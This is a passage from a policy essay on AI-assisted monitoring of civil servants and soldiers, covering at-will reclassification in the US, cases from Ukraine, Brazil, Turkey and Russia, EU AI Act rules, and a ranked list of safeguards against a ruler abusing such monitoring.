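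The administration has also made some officials easier to fire. A rule from February 2026 created a category called Schedule Policy/Career for jobs that influence policy. In June, Trump moved about 8,000 positions into it, which stripped the people in them of most civil service protections. Wagner (2026) reported in *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* that agencies had one week to make the change. The move affected fewer than one in 200 federal civilian workers, but the number may grow. Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* that the State Department was looking for more positions to convert by August. A lawsuit against the rule was under way in October, when Justice Connection (2026) announced a brief in *OPM's Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees' Constitutional Rights*. The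 brief argued that the rule would let the government fire people for their political beliefs.

In other cases, the administration has gone further, arguing that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power, overrides civil service law. The courts have not settled this. In June 2026, a full federal appeals court agreed to hear a challenge to firings based on this argument (Wagner, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*, 2026). In October, Judge Jesse Furman in New York rejected the argument, writing that it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*, 2026).

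Weak job protection makes monitoring more powerful, because a government that can dismiss officials at will does not have to prove that an alert was right.

### The soldiers a ruler still needs

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a broader reason to worry about officials losing discretion. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because these systems need human labour and thought to function. The second influence is easy to miss "because we have never seen its absence". If AI replaces human workers, this influence will weaken even if nobody plans to take power from the public.

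The argument applies especially clearly to soldiers and police, because a government that needs people to use force on its behalf has to avoid orders that too many of them would refuse. On the night of 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, the Stasi officer in charge of passport checks at a Berlin border crossing, could get no clear instructions about the crowd at the gate, so he opened it. A machine programmed to keep the gate closed until it received an order would not have let the crowd through.

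Monitoring leaves officers like Jäger in place, but it can make them behave more like that machine, because an officer whose every move reaches headquarters has less room to improvise. Still, officers' discretion was never a very reliable check. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops into Beijing, but other units went in and killed protesters. Kulveit and colleagues accept that systems run by people have produced abhorrent results, but they argue that such systems also tended to collapse when they failed to meet basic human needs, and that automation could remove even that limit.

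### The democratic case for control

Officials also hide things from good rulers, and secrecy protects those who do harm as well as it protects someone who refuses to rig an election. The absent doctors in Karnataka had plenty of discretion, and their patients suffered for it. Until 1965, registrars in the American South used their discretion over literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. The soldiers who bombed Turkey's parliament in 2016 also hid their intentions from an elected government.

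Officials can also use secrecy to defy lawful policies. In 2020 James Jeffrey, the American envoy for Syria, told the news site Defense One that his team had kept American leaders from learning how many U.S. troops were really there. Trump had promised voters he would bring those troops home. Jeffrey may have been right that leaving would be a mistake, but the decision belonged to the president. An election does little to decide policy if civil servants can choose which of the winner's policies to carry out. Voters also have trouble assigning blame for a failure if they cannot tell whether the minister chose badly or the staff ignored the minister's decision.

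On this view, closer control of officials is part of what voters are owed. OPM's title for its Schedule Policy/Career rule presents it as a way to improve "performance, accountability and responsiveness", and a president can fairly complain about an adviser who secretly works against lawful policy. Slow or inconsistent work is a problem even when officials aren't defying anyone. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) cite a trial in which a model correctly identified fraudulent firms, which inspectors confirmed did not exist, but the tax department was slow and inconsistent in acting. Bullock and colleagues fear a state that uses AI to dominate society, but also one that loses legitimacy to private groups with powerful AI. A government that cannot get its own staff to act would be more exposed to that loss of legitimacy.

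This is a serious objection to any general defence of bureaucratic autonomy. Nagawa is concerned with illiberal leaders, but the law can't make an official's protection depend on whether that official considers the leader illiberal, because many officials will think that of any government they dislike.

### Can legal rights replace secrecy?

Some kinds of discretion deserve protection whoever wins the election. Officials should be able to refuse to do what the law forbids and to give honest advice before a decision. Judges and auditors should be able to decide cases on the evidence. Bribery, neglect and the secret obstruction of a lawful policy deserve no protection. This standard would protect Kwak's refusal but not Jeffrey's concealment.

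Most of the discretion worth protecting can be used openly, so the law can protect it without hiding its use from superiors. German civil servants, for example, must raise doubts about an order's legality with their superior and, if those doubts remain, with the next superior up. If the second superior confirms the order, the civil servant must obey but is no longer personally responsible, unless the act would be recognisably criminal or violate human dignity. Software that reads the file poses no threat to an official who uses this procedure, provided the government respects it.

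Stalling is harder to replace. No legislature is likely to grant a right to carry out orders slowly, and formal objections take time that a soldier outside a parliament doesn't have. The South Korean troops could not know that night how the Constitutional Court would rule four months later. Going slowly let them avoid both open mutiny and full obedience. If monitoring had exposed their slowness at once, more of them might have had to choose between the two, and some would have obeyed.

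Legal rights also need someone to enforce them. The American inspectors general had a clear right to notice, and a judge ruled eight months after their dismissal that the president had violated it, but they did not get their jobs back. Secrecy protects an official immediately and without a court's help. In a country with quick and independent courts, legal rights can replace much of that protection without hiding corruption. They are a poor substitute where the ruler controls the judges. In Turkey after 2016, the courts refused to review the decrees that had dismissed officials.

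## How can monitoring of officials be kept from serving one ruler?

A president who can dismiss the head of a monitoring agency can influence which of its alerts become cases. Brazil and Ukraine have tried to prevent this by giving some of the work to people the president cannot easily remove.

### Watchdogs with their own job security

Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts audits the federal government on behalf of Congress. Congress chooses six of the court's nine members, and the president chooses three with the Senate's approval. All nine have the job security of senior judges. A program called Alice reads new tender notices every day and emails the court's auditors about suspicious ones. Another, Sofia, checks the auditors' draft reports against other records on the companies named in them. The comptroller's office, which answers to the president, developed Alice and credits it with stopping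 tenders worth billions of reais. That figure includes tenders with no proven corruption, since agencies also cancel them over drafting errors.

In October 2015, Brazil's audit court was about to rule on whether President Dilma Rousseff's government had broken budget law. The government asked the Supreme Court to intervene, arguing that the member in charge of the case had publicly prejudged it. The Supreme Court refused, and the audit court unanimously advised Congress to reject the government's accounts. Congress removed Rousseff the following year, partly over similar budget practices, and Brazilians still disagree about whether that was justified. Many of the audit court's members are former politicians, so they may not be neutral even though they are independent of the president.

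Ukraine's National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) investigates senior officials, and a specialised prosecutor's office takes its cases to court. Foreign partners nominate half the commission that shortlists candidates to lead NABU. On 21 July 2025, the state security service and other prosecutors searched the homes of NABU staff, alleging links to Russia. The next day, parliament passed a law giving the prosecutor general, whom the president nominates, power over both bodies' cases. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed it within hours, saying the two bodies had to be cleared of Russian influence.

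Thousands of people protested in Kyiv and other cities despite martial law. The European Union, which was funding Ukraine's government and considering the country's application to join, also objected. On 31 July parliament restored the two bodies' independence by 331 votes to none, though the new law also required polygraph tests for staff with access to state secrets.

That November, NABU accused one of Zelensky's former business partners of running a $100 million kickback scheme involving the state nuclear company. Two ministers lost their jobs, and Zelensky's chief of staff resigned after investigators searched his home. The investigators had relied on about 1,000 hours of recorded conversations, and there were no reports that they used AI. The prosecutor general could have taken the case away from them if the July law had stood.

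Ukraine's parliament and president took away the legal independence of NABU, the country's anti-corruption bureau, in a single day. They restored it because Ukrainians could protest and the government needed European money. A ruler who can suppress protests and fund the government without foreign help would face neither pressure.

### Including the ruler and close allies

Monitoring that exempts the ruler's circle makes selective enforcement easy. By contrast, Ukraine has since 2016 required officials, including the president, ministers, members of parliament and judges, to declare their assets in a public online register. Volodymyr Groysman, then prime minister, declared more than $1 million in cash. A separate agency uses software to compare declarations with other state records and decide which need a full check.

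The people who must file these declarations have repeatedly tried to weaken the system. In October 2020 the Constitutional Court, some of whose judges faced questions about their own declarations, struck down much of the agency's power to check declarations and the criminal penalty for lying in them. Parliament restored both within weeks, with a lighter penalty. In September 2023 parliament voted to resume declarations, which had stopped after Russia's invasion, but to keep the register closed for another year. Tens of thousands of people signed a petition against the closure, and Zelensky vetoed the law.

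Russia, by contrast, has restricted public access to information about officials' finances. In 2016 its land registry replaced the names of the prosecutor general's two sons with strings of letters and digits, after the opposition politician Alexei Navalny had investigated the family's property. In December 2022 President Putin ended the publication of officials' declarations for the duration of the war in Ukraine. Officials still had to file them, so the state could still see information that the public could not.

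Asset registers also reduce privacy. In 2022 the European Union's top court ruled against Lithuania for requiring the online publication of details about officials' partners, because a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. A government can publish an official's property and business interests without publishing everything it uses to check them. It could also publish how many alerts it closed without action, broken down by the official's rank and the reason for closing them, which would help outsiders look for signs of selective enforcement.

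### Citizens with software of their own

Public records let people outside the state monitor officials too. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) argues that AI is a tool of repression but also helps citizens hold governments to account, and that autocratic leaders now find it much harder to hide corruption. It cites Hungary, where the exposure of state corruption helped unseat a powerful incumbent. Its examples from Nepal and Bangladesh are weaker evidence about AI, because the protesters who forced leaders from office there relied on smartphones and social media.

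A Brazilian project gives more direct support. In 2016 volunteers raised money online to build Rosie, a program that searched the expense claims of federal deputies for oddities such as implausibly expensive meals. They reported to the lower house more than 600 claims made by over 200 deputies. The sums were small, and the house itself decided whether anyone had to pay the money back.

Ukraine lets people outside the government monitor its contracts. Its procurement system, Prozorro, publishes tenders, contracts and all bids, including the losing ones. Transparency International Ukraine, an anti-corruption group, uses the data to run a monitoring network, Dozorro, and in 2018 it added software trained on experts' judgments of past tenders. The defence ministry stopped publishing many of its purchases after Russia's 2022 invasion. In January 2023 the journalist Yuriy Nikolov revealed a contract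 under which the ministry was paying more than twice the shop price for eggs. A deputy minister resigned, and parliament required the ministry to publish the prices of non-lethal supplies again.

Nikolov needed a leaked contract because the records were no longer public. Better software would not have helped him find the contract. Citizens' AI is therefore most useful where the state still publishes data, and a ruler can limit its usefulness by publishing less.

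### Keeping fraud data out of political searches

Purpose limits are meant to stop a government that collects data to detect bribery from using it to find critics. American law has several. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their rights to free speech and association, with exceptions for law enforcement and for records that a statute authorises. The Supreme Court has held since 1976 that governments may not dismiss most employees over their party allegiance, and in 1990 it extended this rule to hiring and promotion. Jobs that reasonably require political loyalty are exempt, which gives a president a reason to describe more jobs as political.

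In *Vogt v. Germany* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to nine that Germany had violated a teacher's rights by dismissing her for her activity in the Communist Party. The judges accepted that a state can require civil servants to be loyal to the constitution, but found no evidence that she had done anything wrong at school.

The European Union's AI Act prohibits a narrower practice, using AI to infer people's emotions at work. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban also covers recruitment, but applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. There are exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but under official guidelines, preventing fraud does not count as a safety reason.

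The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work would prohibit a ministry from using AI to read party members' gratitude from their faces, but it might not cover a system that measures only their attention. The guidelines on the ban also exclude emotions inferred from written text, so the ban would not stop a ministry from using a language model to search staff email for resentment of the minister. It is also unclear whether the ban covers systems that predict intentions, such as an intention to resign or disobey. Data protection law, which treats political opinions as especially sensitive, covers some of this gap.

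The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* sets out. The act therefore gives the least protection to soldiers and intelligence officers, whom a ruler worried about coups most wants to watch. A government might also try to extend the exemption to civil servants by calling their monitoring a security matter. Verfassungsblog notes that national security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice, and that other laws may limit the exemption.

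Technical limits can make forbidden searches harder. A procurement office could give its software prices, bids and company records but no email, and allow only a fixed list of queries. The software could then find an official's undeclared family tie to a bidder, but nobody could use it to find officials who had criticised the mayor. Deleting data on a schedule gives more lasting protection, because a later ruler cannot search records that no longer exist. But corruption often comes to light years after the offence, so early deletion also protects corrupt officials.

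### A reason before a search

An investigator who must give a reason before searching a named person's records cannot simply go through a critic's files in the hope of finding an offence. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a private company had read an engineer's personal messages and dismissed him for sending them from a work account. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romanian judges had failed to protect his privacy, and that they should have asked whether he had been warned in advance about the monitoring, how far it went, what justified it and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

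Secret monitoring can still be lawful. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket where stock was disappearing. The manager had good grounds to suspect theft, and the filming lasted ten days and covered only the checkouts. By analogy, a government could secretly check an official it suspected of taking bribes, but would find it much harder to justify reading every official's messages for years.

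American public employees have limited protection against searches by their employer. The Supreme Court ruled in *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987) that a government employer can search an office for work-related reasons without a warrant, as long as the search is reasonable. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), it allowed a police department to read an officer's messages on a work pager because the department wanted to know whether its limit on messages was too low. An agency that could show a similar routine purpose would have a good chance of defending a search of staff email.

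The FBI's experience suggests that requiring officials to give reasons for searches can change their behaviour. The FBI searches intercepted foreign communications, which can include messages to and from Americans. It made about three million searches for Americans' data in the year to November 2021 and about 120,000 in the following year. In between, it began requiring agents to opt in to searching this data and to give a written reason before reading the results. Excluding about 1.9 million earlier searches from one hacking investigation, the number still fell by nearly nine-tenths.

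This rule is harder to apply to AI that scans everyone, because the scan begins without a named suspect. One solution is to replace names with codes until a score passes the threshold, then require approval from outside the agency to reveal the name. Investigators might see, for example, that official 41877 had sold land cheaply to a relative's company, and would have to justify learning who the official was. Codes do less to hide the identity of senior officials, since a port city has only one deputy head of its land office. A ruler could also appoint an approver who accepts every request.

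### Search records that nobody can quietly rewrite

A log of who searched for whom lets a court or a parliamentary committee discover abuses later, provided the people it incriminates cannot change it. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. The system computes a fingerprint for each new log entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

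fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

Deleting a search for a judge's bank records changes every later fingerprint in the log. The agency could hide the deletion by recomputing those fingerprints, so it has to send the latest one to outsiders, such as a court and the opposition, every day. A recomputed chain would then not match their copies. The outsiders can't tell from the fingerprints what was searched, so they also need the power to inspect the log itself. Estonia uses hash chains to protect some government records, and in many state databases it lets citizens see which officials have looked at their data.

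Reviews of FBI logs have exposed abuses. Justice Department reviewers found that someone had searched the intercepted communications for information about more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Other improper searches concerned a US senator and a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief. The public learned of these searches in 2023, when the government released opinions from the court that oversees the programme. In May 2025 the FBI closed the internal office that audited such searches, although the Justice Department and the court could still review them.

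An AI agent could make thousands of searches for a single case file, so a complete log would be too long for auditors to read without AI of their own. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their most advanced systems with several parties, which would help if those parties included courts and legislatures. Even then, the log could not record searches that a ruler ordered on a different system.

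### Human review, notice and appeal

Monitoring will lead to accusations against innocent officials, and most of them can show their innocence only if they learn of the accusation and someone with authority listens. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists the systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, including those that evaluate workers' performance and behaviour or influence promotion and dismissal. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers using such systems must tell the workers affected, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Public authorities must also check that the system is in an EU database before they use it. Under Article 86, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, people seriously affected by a decision have the right to a clear explanation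 of the system's role in it.

An agency could try to avoid these duties by claiming that the software only advises a human. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that draft guidelines from the European Commission would make this difficult, because systems that profile people could not use the act's exemption for minor tasks.

None of these duties is in force yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed them.

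| Rule in the EU AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring workers' emotions from biometric data | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for new AI systems that evaluate workers | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for systems that public authorities already use by then | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

A ministry that started using a monitoring system in November 2027 and did not change its design would therefore have until August 2030 to comply. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one had been published.

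A 1988 amendment to the US Privacy Act already offers something similar. Federal agencies that match personnel or payroll databases to look for wrongdoing must generally verify the result independently before they punish anyone, and give the person notice and a chance to contest it. The law has exceptions for security checks and some criminal investigations, and enforcing it requires a functioning appeals body or court.

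From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used software to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. The state later rechecked about 22,000 decisions the software had made alone and found that 93% were wrong. Where staff had been involved, 44% were wrong. Human review seems to have reduced errors, though the two groups of cases may have differed. Even with it, thousands of innocent people were accused of fraud.

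Review also takes staff that governments may not have. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Agriculture Department, who told a conference in October that "we just don't have the resources anymore" to keep a person involved in AI tasks. Rojas was talking about AI in general, not staff monitoring, and he wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges. An adviser at the border agency disagreed and supported keeping humans involved.

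Rojas's point about resources is serious. In the earlier estimate, reviewing 20,000 alerts for 40 hours each would take 400 investigators a year. If budget cuts leave 40 investigators, each alert gets four hours, which may be too little to find a soil survey in a paper folder. But the agency could keep the 40-hour review and examine only the 2,000 strongest alerts, letting the others expire without any effect on the officials. Cutting staff would then reduce the amount of monitoring but not the quality of review. Software with minimal privileges fits this approach because it could draft a file but not suspend anyone.

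Appeals can also come too late or change nothing, as Yüksel Yalçınkaya found when a Turkish court upheld his conviction despite the European judgment.

### Channels for people who see abuse from inside

The engineers and investigators who run a monitoring system are the most likely to know if a minister is using it against critics. A 2019 European Union directive protects people who report certain breaches of EU law, including to an outside authority and, in some cases, the press. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that the report was not the reason. The directive leaves out much of national security, so an engineer in an intelligence service may have to rely on weaker national law.

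Legal protection for whistleblowers helps only after the employer knows who made the report. Barcelona's city government has run an anonymous online channel since 2017, using software that hides the sender's internet address. But an official who opened a secret file and reported its contents an hour later could still be identified from the file's access log. Because the logs used to detect improper searches can also reveal whistleblowers, the auditors who read them should be outside the agency and have no power to pass on names.

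The United States has an independent Office of Special Counsel to protect federal whistleblowers. President Trump dismissed its head, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025, although the law allowed dismissal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. A judge reinstated Dellinger, but an appeals court let the dismissal take effect, and he dropped the case.

### Which safeguards survive a hostile ruler?

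No study has compared these safeguards directly, so the ranking below is a judgement. It is based on how many people outside the ruler's control would have to give in for a safeguard to fail, and how hard the safeguard would be to undo after a change of government.

| Rank | Safeguard | How a hostile ruler could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public records that cover the ruler and allies | Stop publishing new records |
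| 2 | A watchdog the ruler cannot dismiss | Change the law or capture the appointments |
| 3 | Limits on purpose, backed by separate databases and deletion | Order agencies to combine their data and keep it |
| 4 | Search logs with fingerprints held outside | Search on another system |
| 5 | Outside channels for whistleblowers | Trace and punish the people who use them |
| 6 | Notice and appeal | Control the courts, ignore them or wait |
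| 7 | A stated reason before a search | Appoint people who accept any reason |
| 8 | Human review inside the agency | Replace the reviewers or give them too little time |

Public records rank first among the safeguards because a ruler cannot recall copies that journalists and foreign groups have already downloaded. The records can't stop a purge, but they keep evidence of the ruler's own conduct available. An independent watchdog can do more while it lasts, since it can bring cases against the ruler's friends. It ranks second because a loyal parliament can change the laws that give it its powers, though the change is public and gives people a chance to resist, as in Ukraine.

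Purpose limits rank where they do mainly because they include deleting records. Separate databases alone may not keep records apart for long, since 41 Turkish institutions handed theirs over on written request. Logs and whistleblowers can reveal an abuse, but somebody else has to act on it. Notice and appeal rank sixth because a hostile ruler will try to control the courts. In a country with fast, independent courts, they would rank near the top, since there they do more than any other safeguard to correct honest mistakes.

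The two lowest safeguards depend on people whom the ruler can usually appoint. They are still worth having under an ordinary government, where careless searches and false alarms are more common than plots to stay in power. Under a hostile government, the reviewer's signature may help the ruler by making a political dismissal look like the result of a fair procedure.
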